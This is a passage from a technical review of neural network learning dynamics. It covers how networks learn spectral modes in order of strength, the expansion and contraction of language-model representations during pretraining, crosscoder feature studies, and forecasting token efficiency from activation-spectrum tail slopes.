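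Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on normal patches and on patches with phases swapped between the classes. At first it did equally well on both sets, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped set, because it had begun to use the phases.

They then removed the useful information from the amplitudes in two ways. In one version, they set every amplitude to 1, which made the spectrum flat. In the other, they gave the lace patches the amplitudes of the cotton patches, so both classes had the same amplitudes and the spectrum kept its natural power-law shape. The network could distinguish the classes only by phase in both versions, yet it learned much sooner with the natural spectrum. The images had the same overall norm, so brightness or contrast doesn't explain the difference. A ResNet18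 showed the same pattern on a ten-class version of ImageNet and on CIFAR-100.

A simplified model suggests why. A single neuron with N inputs has to distinguish Gaussian noise from inputs with the same mean and covariance but an altered phase at one frequency, so the classes differ only in fourth-order statistics. The neuron's weights start out random, and their overlap with the informative direction is about 1/√N. A fourth-order signal depends on the fourth power of this overlap, so it starts at about 1/N². Ricci and colleagues prove that with a flat spectrum, training on one new example per step fails to find the informative direction if the number of steps is much smaller than N³, and succeeds if it is much larger than N³·log²N. For 256 pixels, N³ is about 17 million.

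An uneven spectrum multiplies the signal by λ², where λ is the eigenvalue at the informative frequency. If λ is about √N, the signal rises to 1/N, as it would with a second-order difference, and the number of steps should be roughly proportional to N. The conference abstract by Ricci and colleagues describes the speed-up as proved, but the full paper states it as a conjecture because they did not calculate one of the noise terms. The conjecture also assumes that the informative frequency is among the strong ones.

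In a simulation with N = 300, the neuron first aligned with all the strong components, including those that carried no information about the class. It later dropped the uninformative ones and kept the informative direction.

### How much data a direction needs

The labels have more influence in *neural low-degree filtering*, a simplified model of training from *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026). It builds a network one layer at a time. For each layer, it averages y·z·zᵀ over the training set, where z is an image's current representation and y is its label. It then keeps the eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value and passes the result through a random nonlinear layer.

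If the two classes are equally common and have labels +1 and −1, this average is half the difference between the two classes' averages of z·zᵀ. A direction along which both classes vary equally cancels out, however large its variance. The procedure approximates early training in a network with very small starting weights, when each neuron's weights grow exponentially along these eigenvectors.

With few images, random fluctuations hide the weaker eigenvectors. Dandi and colleagues derive a noise level of at most about r·√(D/n), where n is the number of images, D is the number of directions still available and r is the typical size of the candidate features. A direction whose true correlation with the labels is ρ therefore emerges once n is well above r²D/ρ². If r and D stay the same, a direction with half the correlation needs four times as many images.

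On CIFAR-10, the measured overlaps of individual eigenvectors rose near the predicted sample sizes. This supports the idea that eigenvectors are learned in order as the amount of data grows, but it isn't direct evidence that they are learned in order during training. The eigenvectors also come from the simplified procedure, although that procedure matches or beats layer-by-layer gradient descent when there are few images and few training steps, so it captures at least some of what happens early.

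### Self-supervised networks learn in steps

Self-supervised learning uses no labels. In a common version, the network receives two random crops of the same image and learns to give them similar embeddings (lists of output numbers), while keeping the embeddings of different images varied. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* that such networks learn their embeddings one dimension at a time.

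They solved a linear model of a method called Barlow Twins. Let x and x′ be the two crops, and let Γ be the average of ½(xx′ᵀ + x′xᵀ) over all pairs. If the crops were identical and the data centred, Γ would be the covariance of the images and its eigenvectors would be their principal components. With different crops, the strongest eigenvectors are patterns that tend to be strong in both. The loss compares the correlations between the two sets of embeddings with the identity matrix, so each dimension has a target strength of 1. From suitably aligned starting weights, the strength λⱼ of a dimension follows

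dλⱼ/dt = 8γⱼλⱼ(1 − λⱼ)

where γⱼ is the eigenvalue of Γ. This is again the logistic equation, although the model has only one layer of weights. The growth in proportion to size comes from the loss, in which the weights appear multiplied by themselves.

Because all the targets are equal, halving γ exactly doubles the waiting time for modes with the same starting strength. For example, three modes with γ = 4, 2 and 1 that start at 0.001 reach 0.5 at times 0.22, 0.43 and 0.86. The loss is the sum of (1 − λⱼ)², so with small starting weights it tracks the number of modes not yet learned. Each mode lowers the loss by one unit when it appears, whether it is weak or strong, unlike in a supervised linear network.

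Simon and colleagues tested the linear model on pairs of crops from 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that the results matched the predicted times very closely. They then trained a ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network, with three self-supervised methods: Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. With small starting weights, the loss fell in steps, and at each step one more eigenvalue of the embeddings rose from near zero. The eigenvalues of hidden layers rose at the same times. With ordinary starting weights, the steps were less distinct, but the eigenvalues still formed a low group and a high group and moved from one to the other during training. The researchers did not immediately see steps with a fourth method, BYOL.

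The theory is less successful at predicting which directions a deep network learns. Predictions from the network's neural tangent kernel at the start of training were poor. Predictions from the kernel after training captured a little over half of the space spanned by the embeddings. The evidence that networks learn in steps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the theory identifies the right modes.

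### When the components come from the finished network

Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, trained supervised ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and looked for an order in how their representations developed. They computed the principal components of the finished network's activations and projected the activations from every earlier epoch onto them. The strongest components were almost fully developed after one epoch. Weaker ones converged gradually, some only in the final epochs. Single neurons showed no clear division into early-developing and late-developing groups. The pattern persisted when they added spatial constraints that made neurons with similar functions cluster together.

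They conclude that principal components, not neurons, are the natural units for studying visual learning. But the strength of these components may depend on when the network learned them, because features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that the variance of an easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning a harder one.

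So a component's strength may be a result of its being learned early rather than the cause. Sorting the finished network's components by variance partly sorts them by when they were learned, so using that ranking as evidence that strength sets the order is circular. Components from a second trained network would have the same problem, because the order of learning would have shaped them too.

Large components can emerge late in training, so the result isn't true by definition. Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets, whose residual connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged, to identify the colour, texture and shape of objects. The networks learned shape most slowly, but it took up the most variance in their final representations. In convolutional networks without residual connections, colour was the easiest feature to learn and also took up the most variance.

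Projection onto a fixed basis creates a further bias against weak components. Suppose that the finished network has two components with variances 100 and 1, and that the activations at an earlier epoch are the same except for a rotation of about 6 degrees (0.1 radians). Across images, the earlier and final values have a correlation above 0.999 along the strong component but only 0.71 along the weak one, because the rotation mixes a little of the strong component into the weak one. The weak component therefore looks much less mature, although the same small rotation affects both.

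The comparison with neurons has a similar weakness. A neuron usually responds to a mixture of components, so its activity averages over those learned early and those learned late. Randomly rotated axes would probably also show little difference between early and late. They would be a useful control for the claim that principal components are special.

An experimenter can avoid the circularity by defining the modes and their strengths before training, then changing the strengths and checking whether the learning order changes. Whitening the data and flattening its Fourier spectrum are two ways to change the strengths.

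| Study | Where the modes come from | Can training change them? | What the experimenters varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacohen and Weinshall | input images | no | input variances, by whitening |
| Ricci and colleagues | Fourier waves of the inputs | no | amplitudes |
| Simon and colleagues, linear model | pairs of crops | no | none of the strengths |
| Simon and colleagues, ResNet-50 | current embeddings | yes | size of the starting weights |
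| Chen and Bonner | finished network's activations | yes | spatial constraints |

For a hidden layer, the components of the untrained network's activations would also be a fixed reference, but they might be a poor one because the initial kernel predicted the embeddings of ResNets badly. Another option is to force a network to learn a chosen feature first and measure how much larger it becomes. That would show how much of a component's final strength comes from being learned early.

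A similar question arises outside vision. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) discusses OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. OpenFold's early predictions look roughly like its final prediction projected onto that prediction's first principal components. Experimenters could instead take the components from the protein's measured structure, which training can't affect.

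### Strength or frequency?

Biderman and colleagues also raise a more general objection, that networks may simply favour patterns that are common in the training data. If common patterns in nature, or in the datasets people collect, happen to have simple statistics and low spatial frequencies, a bias towards common patterns would look like a bias towards simple ones. They don't test this possibility.

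Strength and frequency are hard to separate because variance depends on both. A feature of size a that is present in a share p of the images has variance a²p(1 − p). At equal size, a feature in half of the images has 2.8 times the variance of one in a tenth of them. Lampinen and colleagues compared features with these two frequencies and found that the rarer ones accounted for less variance in the trained network. They suggest that common features are learned earlier because they receive more updates. But the rarer features had less variance in the inputs, which could also explain the result.

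The experiments that change the spectrum are more informative. Whitening and flattening change the size of a pattern but not the number of images that contain it. Whitening disrupted the order of learning, and flattening delayed the use of phases. Both changes should have had little effect if only frequency mattered, so frequency alone can't explain the bias towards strong components. It could still contribute, and it might explain more of the progression from means to higher-order statistics, where nobody has varied size and frequency separately.

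A direct way to test whether variance or frequency sets the order of learning is to make the rare feature larger. A feature in a tenth of the images has the same variance as one in half of them if it is 1.67 times as large. A network should then learn the two at about the same time if variance sets the order, but should still learn the common one first if frequency does.

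## Language models: how representations spread and contract during pretraining

The question of strength or frequency also arises with text, where a few tokens (words or pieces of words) are very common and most are rare. As with images, nobody can write down the modes in advance. Researchers instead study checkpoints, copies of a model that developers save during pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text.

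### Collapse, expansion and contraction

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the activation spectrum during the pretraining of two families of open models. The models were Ai2's OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and EleutherAI's Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint, took the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage, and computed the eigenvalues of their covariance. They then calculated the effective rank from these eigenvalues, using Liu and colleagues' formula, and fitted a power law to the eigenvalues to get its exponent.

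The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank changed direction at least twice. Li and colleagues describe three phases. In the short "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was still climbing to its full value, the activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the activations spread into many more directions, and the effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the "compression-seeking" phase, the variance became concentrated in the leading directions again. In the larger OLMo model, more expansion and contraction followed late in training.

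The phases also appeared in intermediate layers and in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they did not depend on the number or length of the passages. But the researchers could not retrain such large models from several random starts, so it is unclear how much the timing varies. The collapse also coincides with the rise in the learning rate, and these runs can't show whether the schedule causes it.

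A two-layer linear network goes through the first two phases. Its effective rank drops as it learns the strongest mode, then rises as it learns the weaker ones. The model has no mechanism that would make the effective rank fall again, so the contraction needs another explanation.

Representations can contract without the network losing modes, because effective rank depends only on each direction's share of the variance. Suppose four eigenvalues grow from 4, 2, 1 and 1 to 12, 3, 1.5 and 1.5. Every direction gains variance, but the effective rank falls from 3.4 to 2.7 because the strongest direction grows by the largest factor.

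### What the models could do in each phase

To connect the phases to abilities, Li and colleagues tested Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They first measured how closely each model followed the short phrases in its training text by comparing it with a simple lookup model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training text and predicts whatever followed it there. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers to trivia questions rose during the expansion phase, peaked near the end of that phase, and then stayed level or fell slightly.

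They also measured accuracy on two sets of questions, without giving the models any worked examples.

| Phase | Effective rank | What improved at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | falls quickly | no ability identified |
| Expansion | rises two- to threefold | match with short phrases from the training text; multiple-choice science questions (SciQ) |
| Contraction | falls | trivia questions without answer options (TriviaQA); science questions continue to improve |

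Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about the time the correlation with the lookup model levelled off. Li and colleagues suggest that the models store short phrases while the spectrum expands and learn to use longer contexts while it contracts.

The evidence for this account is mostly a match in timing, and the paper describes its findings as mainly correlational. Trivia questions often ask about rare facts, which a model might learn late regardless of how its spectrum changes. A stronger test would add a training penalty that keeps the spectrum broad and check whether accuracy on TriviaQA still rises.

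The models also do not come to rely only on the leading directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten directions, accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23% in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and from 97% to 16% in the larger OLMo model. Guessing gives 25%. Removing the top directions made little difference, much as Quemy found for GPT-2.

The training objective can also make the spectrum spread or contract. In a model with 8 billion parameters, effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and then on human preferences, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the model's chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts but lowered it for 256 attempts. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model explores fewer solutions after its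 effective rank falls.

### Why a spectrum might contract again

A small solvable model reproduces all three phases. A matrix θ turns an input x into d features θx, and a second matrix W turns those features into one score per class, where the classes stand in for tokens. Gradient descent trains both matrices on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting the next token. Li and colleagues derive that the model tends to learn common classes before rare ones and to encode new information along directions that are already strong.

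At first the common classes separate from one another, and the main directions of θ and W line up. The features then spread out as predictions for the common classes become more confident, which raises the effective rank. Finally the rare classes begin to separate. Because there are fewer feature dimensions than classes, the rare classes have to share directions with classes the model has already learned. The strongest direction receives most of the new variance, so the effective rank falls.

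The contraction occurs only when some classes are more common than others and there are fewer dimensions than classes. In experiments that removed either condition, the features expanded and then levelled off without contracting. Real language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are more common than others and vocabularies are much larger than layers are wide.

In this model, learning rare classes late in training makes the spectrum more head-heavy, whereas the spectrum becomes less head-heavy when each new mode has its own direction. A growing head can therefore be a sign that the network is learning rare classes. This makes it harder to judge progress from the spectrum, including from the tail exponent that Liu and colleagues use for forecasts. The derivation assumes linear features, so it is uncertain whether the same mechanism operates in a full Transformer. A direct test would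 be to pretrain a small Transformer on artificial text with equally common tokens, which should make the contraction disappear.

### When individual features appear

The spectrum shows how many directions carry variance but not what they represent. To study what they represent, researchers can use a crosscoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. On a given piece of text, a feature is equally active at every checkpoint, but it has a separate direction and length for each one. If a feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, training the crosscoder shrinks its length there to almost zero, so the length shows when the language model acquires the feature.

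In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B across 32 checkpoints. Some features existed in the untrained network, dropped sharply and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and usually lasted for most of the remaining checkpoints. Even features that existed both before and after step 1,000 turned almost perpendicular to their earlier directions at that point.

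Before that point, the models had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Their loss had come close to the lowest value a model can reach using these frequencies alone. This fits the finding that image networks use simple statistics before complex ones.

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They respond when a token reappears and help predict whatever followed it the first time. Features that depend on the wider context formed over the same period.

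Rated complexity explains only about a tenth of the variation in when features peak. Ge and colleagues asked a language model to rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time. Dependence between features may matter too. Earlier research found that the attention heads behind induction need the output of heads that look at the previous token, so induction would come later even if it were the stronger mode. Explanations based on fixed rates or on growth in proportion to size don't include this dependence.

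Ge and colleagues gave each feature a dimensionality, which is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others and ½ if it shares its direction with one equally long feature. The total across features fell at first, then rose around step 1,000 and ended at about 70% of the layer's dimensions in Pythia-160M. This resembles the first two of the three phases, collapse and expansion, but they report no later contraction. This is probably because the measure doesn't account for how often each feature is active, and so how much variance it contributes. The variance can concentrate on a few directions while the features still occupy many.

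In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for features that matter for grammar. They studied three models of about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families, and tested whether each model preferred the verb form that agrees with the subject. For each feature, they estimated how much this preference would weaken if the feature were set to zero, and compared these estimates across three checkpoints.

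The Pythia model's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. At 2 million tokens per step, that is roughly steps 64 to 2,000, which includes the turning point at step 1,000. The table gives four of the features Bayazit and colleagues list for this model, with each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
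|---|---|---|---|
| the word ending "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| nouns formed from verbs | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| the word "man" or the letters "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |

The first three rows fit a shift from pieces of words to grammatical categories, but the last row does not, because its feature mattered early, then hardly at all, and then again. In the OLMo model, the activations kept changing long after accuracy levelled off at about 33 billion tokens.

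Ge and colleagues saw similar replacements in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates the subject from the verb. Features for plural nouns contributed first, and features that mark the phrase or its end came later and alternated as the largest contributor. Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the model's choice of verb.

The two crosscoder studies provide good evidence that language models develop features over a long period and replace some of them. They provide weaker evidence that strong modes come first, because neither study measured a feature's strength independently of training.

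### Attention patterns learned one at a time

An artificial task lets researchers set the strengths in advance. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a Transformer with one layer and three attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier positions the model reads from. In the training sequences, each token depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four. The nearest group had the strongest influence on the next token and the farthest group the weakest.

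The heads specialized gradually. At step 60, all three attended mainly to the strongest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group while the other two stayed on the first, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The predictions changed in matching stages, first resembling those of a model that could use only the previous four tokens, then eight, then all 12.

The network learned the three groups in separate stages when their strengths clearly differed, and the stages overlapped more as the strengths became closer. When all three groups had equal strength, it learned one first and then the other two together. Smaller starting weights in the attention layer slowed learning. When these weights started at zero, the heads stayed identical and the network learned only one pattern. Learning also stopped early when there was little training data, and with 600 sequences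 the network gave almost no weight to the third group.

Yüksel and colleagues derive the two kinds of behaviour, shared and divided attention, for a simplified regression task under gradient flow. This is the clearest case here of a Transformer learning modes in order of strength, because the experimenters set and varied the strengths themselves. But the task has only three modes, and natural text has no such neat groups.

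Earlier work describes the same kind of growth in the weights. In *Transformers Learn Through Gradual Rank Increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues found that the difference between a Transformer's current and starting weights gradually increases in rank. They proved this for diagonal weight matrices with small initialisation, and their experiments showed that it can also happen without those assumptions.

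### Counting modes in the weight updates

The number of modes also depends on the task. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) saved a network's weights at regular intervals and applied the singular value decomposition to the changes between them. Each resulting mode is a direction in weight space along which many weights move together in fixed proportions. These modes of the weight updates differ from the modes of the data or the activations. Honarvar measured each mode's importance by multiplying the movement along it by the effect of that movement on the output.

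The experiments used 675 very small Transformers and three tasks: repeating the last token (copying), recalling what had followed a token the first time it appeared (induction), and memorising random labels. All the networks ended with perfect accuracy on their training data. After 50,000 steps, the participation ratio of the modes' effects averaged 3.8 for copying, 11.0 for induction and 13.0 for random labels. The copying networks settled on a few modes early, while the others came to use more during training.

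In the setting where Honarvar tested how many modes were needed to reproduce all the trained network's predictions, one was enough for induction, while copying needed two. A ratio of 11 therefore does not mean that induction needs 11 modes to get the right answers. The other modes made the scores more accurate without changing which token scored highest. The ratio also depends on how the effects are added up. For induction on short sequences, the average ratio at a single checkpoint was 8.3, but in one such setting it was about 2 when Honarvar first summed each mode's effects over training.

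Honarvar tested whether learning depends on the leading modes by training five networks on induction, then restarting each from the same weights with all movement blocked along one, three or five of its leading modes. One group of control runs blocked modes with similar amounts of movement but less effect on the output. Another blocked scrambled versions of the leading modes, in which the same amounts of movement fell on different weights.

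| Directions blocked | Held-out accuracy at step 7,000 |
|---|---|
| none | 96% |
| leading modes | 22–39% |
| modes with similar movement | 86–89% |
| scrambled leading modes | about 96% |

Blocking a single direction in the space of 13,472 weights reduced accuracy to 30%, which is strong evidence that the direction matters for learning on that path. The controls with similar movement did somewhat worse on average than the unblocked networks, but their results varied widely, and 13 of the 15 runs passed 90% by step 10,000. None of the networks with blocked leading modes passed 90% by then, but training stopped at that step, so blocking may only have delayed them. Blocking five modes did less damage than blocking one, and nobody has explained why.

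In a real language model, Pythia-70M, the same method shows that a few strong modes can miss much of what determines the model's choice of token. A reconstruction from 20 of 50 update modes captured 97% of the variation in how the model's scores on unseen text changed, but it never chose the same most likely token as the model. Numerical error accounts for part of this failure. With a more accurate calculation and twice as many checkpoints, a reconstruction from 80 of 100 modes matched the model's choice 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the complete updates. The modes that Honarvar left out therefore contained much of the information that decides between tokens.

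### Why effective rank rises in some studies and falls in others

Boix-Adserà and colleagues report that rank increases during training, while Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that effective rank falls in image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models. The two findings are compatible because they concern different matrices. Boix-Adserà and colleagues measure the difference between the current and initial weights, which starts at zero. Yunis measures the whole weight matrix, which starts out random, with many directions of similar size.

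Suppose a weight matrix starts with 100 singular values of 1, and training adds 20 to one, then 10 to a second and 5 to a third. The table gives the effective rank of the whole matrix and of the learned change, both computed from the singular values.

| Modes learned | Whole matrix | Learned change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 70 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 65 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.6 |

Each new mode makes the learned change broader but the whole matrix narrower, unless the initialisation is small. In that case the random background is negligible, so the whole matrix becomes broader along with the learned change.

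Training can also shrink the background. Yunis found that weight decay, which continually pulls all weights towards zero, makes the effective rank fall further. The largest singular values grew fastest, and their directions settled well before the end of training, as the two-layer linear theory suggests. But neighbouring layers did not line up as that theory assumes, which means the mechanism must be at least partly different. Networks trained on random labels ended with a much higher effective rank than networks trained on true labels, so the fall depends on the task's structure as well as on the optimiser.

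Activations are a further complication because their spectrum depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that training compresses the features of an image classifier until most layers have an effective rank near zero. Their measure counts only directions that are large enough to matter at a chosen resolution, so it can fall below 1, which is the minimum under the entropy formula. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also reports a lower effective rank after training.

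| Work | What it measures | At the start | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | change in the weights | zero | rises |
| Simon and colleagues, small starting weights | embeddings of image networks | near zero | rises in steps |
| Yunis | whole weight matrices | random, many directions | falls |
| Li and Xu | features of an image classifier | random features | falls |
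| Li and colleagues | last-layer activations of language models | random features | falls, rises, falls |

The observed pattern also depends on which checkpoints are compared. A researcher who compares only the first and last checkpoints of a language model can miss the expansion between them, and one who starts after the collapse sees the expansion first. Different measures can also give conflicting counts for the same network. In the small Transformers that Honarvar trained, the change in the output layer had a similar participation ratio for all three tasks, although the number of update modes differed by a factor of about three.

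### One direction that can hide the others

In the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large activation values concentrate most of the variance in one principal component. Delisle and Tan found that this component accounted for 91% to 93% of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M, but only 6% after the final normalisation, which rescales the activations before the output. This dominance arises during training, since the share was 4% to 5% in the untrained network.

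Effective rank says little about the remaining directions when one is this large. If the top component has a share w, and the others would have an effective rank of N on their own, the definition gives

effective rank = e^(h(w)) · N^(1 − w), where h(w) = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w)

With N = 300, the effective rank is about 2.1 when w is 0.92 and about 267 when w is 0.06. If training doubles N, the effective rank rises by 6% in the first case and 92% in the second. The same expansion would therefore be hard to detect in a middle layer but obvious after the final normalisation.

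This effect is a smaller concern for Li and colleagues' main results, because they measured the last layer. It matters more for their results from intermediate layers, where a collapse could partly reflect these large values appearing rather than the model learning the strongest part of the task. Using only the final token of each passage avoids the first position, where these values often occur. That would solve the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Pythia-160M the top component still held 88% of the variance after Delisle and Tan left out the first position.

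The top component's share also depends on passage length. In one layer of Pythia-160M, it was 88% for passages of up to 128 tokens and 33% for passages of 2,049 tokens. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need to use the same texts, passage lengths and token positions. Reporting the effective rank both with and without the top component would show whether the other directions had spread.

The same large values can distort crosscoders. Delisle and Tan trained several on the same two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, changing only the random start, and compared the 50 features that contributed most to each reconstruction. Only about 3% of these features recurred from one crosscoder to another, compared with 70% of the whole dictionary. Broad trends over thousands of features, such as the turning point at step 1,000, are therefore more trustworthy than the history of a single prominent feature.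 The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues may be less affected because they were trained with a penalty on large feature activity. A similar penalty made the top features reproducible in dictionaries for a single checkpoint. Removing the top component before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of recurring top features from 3% to 93%.

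## Forecasting training efficiency from the weak end of the activation spectrum

The slope of an activation spectrum over its weak modes doesn't depend on the size of the leading eigenvalue. Suppose the eigenvalue at rank 100 is three times the one at rank 200, which gives a tail exponent of about 1.58. If one direction then grows until it holds 92% of the variance, every other mode's share shrinks by a factor of 12.5, but the ratio between ranks 100 and 200 stays at three. The effective rank, however, would fall sharply.

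Liu and colleagues use this slope to forecast how much text a language model will need to reach a given loss. They tested the forecast on models with up to 3.57 billion parameters. For a given architecture, the batch sizes that produced the flattest tails early in training nearly always needed the fewest tokens.

### From held-out text to a slope

The models are based on modded-NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small model like GPT-2 as fast as possible. Liu and colleagues rebuilt its history as 16 successive versions of a 12-layer model, each adding one change to the version before. They call the training runs of one version a family. Runs within a family differ in batch size and in the learning rate that suits it, and the forecast is made only within a family. The procedure has five steps.

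1. Choose a learning rate for each batch size. Most 12-layer families have batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 sequences, each 65,536 tokens long. The candidate rates train for 50 million tokens, the better half continue to 150 million, and the better half of those continue to 500 million.
2. Train with the chosen rate until the validation loss reaches 3.2, and count the training tokens used.
3. Run the same held-out text, about 33.5 million tokens, through every saved checkpoint and collect the last layer's activations at all positions.
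4. Compute the normalised activation spectrum and fit its tail exponent over a fixed window of ranks. The window is 100 to 200 for 12 layers, 200 to 400 for 36 layers and 400 to 800 for 48 layers.
5. Rank the batch sizes by their slope early in training and compare this order with the order of their token counts.

The layers have 768, 1,280 and 1,600 dimensions, so the windows lie further toward the weak end of the spectrum in the larger models, even as a proportion of its length. The one-layer Fourier model gives a reason for this shift but can't predict where the window should be for a given Transformer. Liu and colleagues describe their choice of window as an empirical protocol.

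### How spectra differ at the same loss

Even at the same loss, runs within a family had spectra that differed systematically with batch size. The small Transformer trained on the cyclic task had shown this too, but these models learned from ordinary web text.

To see how much of the difference could be chance, Liu and colleagues trained one configuration, FlexWin with batches of 16 sequences, from two more random starts. In FlexWin, the attention range grows during training. After 3,000 steps, or about 3.1 billion tokens, the three activation spectra almost coincided. The spectra differ much more between batch sizes. However, the check covers only one batch size in one architecture, and the order of two neighbouring batch sizes can depend on a small difference in slope.

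The optimiser is another possible cause. Most of the models used Muon for the hidden layers' weight matrices and Adam for everything else. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, scales each weight's step using a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Muon instead gives every singular direction of a matrix update the same size. Liu and colleagues retrained a late version, LSWA, with Adam throughout. The spectra still varied with batch size, so Muon isn't necessary for the effect, but Muon makes the differences larger, especially in the leading modes.

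They attribute this to noise in small batches. A gradient from a batch of size B contains random directions whose strength falls as 1/√B, so they are 5.7 times stronger with one sequence than with 32. Muon raises these directions to the same size as the informative ones, which makes its updates depend more on batch size than Adam's do. The argument is plausible, but a comparison in a single architecture can't confirm it.

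Muon also changes the spectrum in other ways. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters with both optimisers. Averaged over the layers, the effective rank was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam, and the ten strongest directions held 82.7% of the energy with Muon and 86.3% with Adam. The models had received equal amounts of training but may not have reached equal loss, so part of the gap may be because one had learned more than the other.

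Batch size also affects the three phases Li and colleagues described. In the versions Liu and colleagues examined, collapse, expansion and contraction were clearest at intermediate batch sizes. With very small or very large batches, the effective rank often moved in only one direction or hardly changed.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 108 small models trained with different batch sizes and other settings. The effective rank of the last layer's activations varied little with batch size and didn't account for differences in performance. Larger batches did raise the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns those activations into a score for each token, but didn't reliably improve the loss.

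Kulkarni and colleagues used only the final token of each text and did not match the models by loss. They also measured effective rank, which can miss a change confined to a range of weak modes. Their result therefore does not rule out that models with equal loss have different tail slopes, but it is a reason not to treat a broad spectrum as a sign of a good model.

The spectral differences may correspond to differences in what the models have learned. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) builds on an earlier finding that batch size shifts the point at which induction heads form. Measuring the activation spectrum and induction head formation in the same runs would show whether the two are connected.

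### Flatter early tails went with fewer tokens

Runs with steeper early tails tended to need more tokens to reach the target. The rank correlation between the early tail exponent and the number of tokens averaged 0.97 in the 12-layer families and 0.95 in the models with 36 and 48 layers. In the small Transformer for the cyclic task, the slope over ranks 10 to 40 put five batch sizes in the right order about 20% of the way through training.

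A rank correlation takes only the order of the runs into account. If d is the difference between a run's two ranks and n is the number of runs, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With so few runs, only a few high values are possible.

| Batch sizes compared | ρ if two neighbours swap places | Chance of a perfect order at random | Chance of at most one such swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (most 12-layer families) | 0.94 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 120 |
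| 4 (36 and 48 layers) | 0.80 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 6 |

The average would be 0.97 if half the 12-layer families were in perfect order and the other half had one swap each. For the larger models, 0.95 corresponds to one swap in every four families. A single family of large models is therefore very weak evidence, and the argument depends on the agreement between families.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the families are not independent. Each version includes the changes made in earlier ones, and in most of them the most efficient batch size was about 8 sequences, while training with smaller batches took substantially more tokens. If the order of the slopes is also similar across families, adding more families mostly repeats the same result.

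Batch size could also affect the slope and the token count separately, even if the slope is unrelated to how fast the weak modes develop. Noise alone is an unlikely explanation, because it would flatten the tail when batches are small, but the small batches, which needed more tokens, had steeper tails. To rule out other ways batch size could affect both, an experimenter could keep it fixed, vary the learning rate, and check whether the slope still predicts the token count. The search for learning rates produces such runs.

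How useful the forecast is in practice depends on how it compares with a much simpler one, the loss at the same early checkpoint. Liu and colleagues themselves pick learning rates by early loss. A high rank correlation also doesn't show how many tokens the better batch size would save, which someone paying for the training would want to know.

### When and where the signal appears

The correlation for ranks 100 to 200 usually peaked about 20% of the way through training. It changed differently before and after that point in different versions, which Liu and colleagues sort into three groups.

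| Versions | Course of the correlation | Explanation by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ValueMix, U-Net, FixedWin, FlexWin, SparseV, TruncRoPE | rises smoothly, then stays high | a single change lets the tail develop at one pace |
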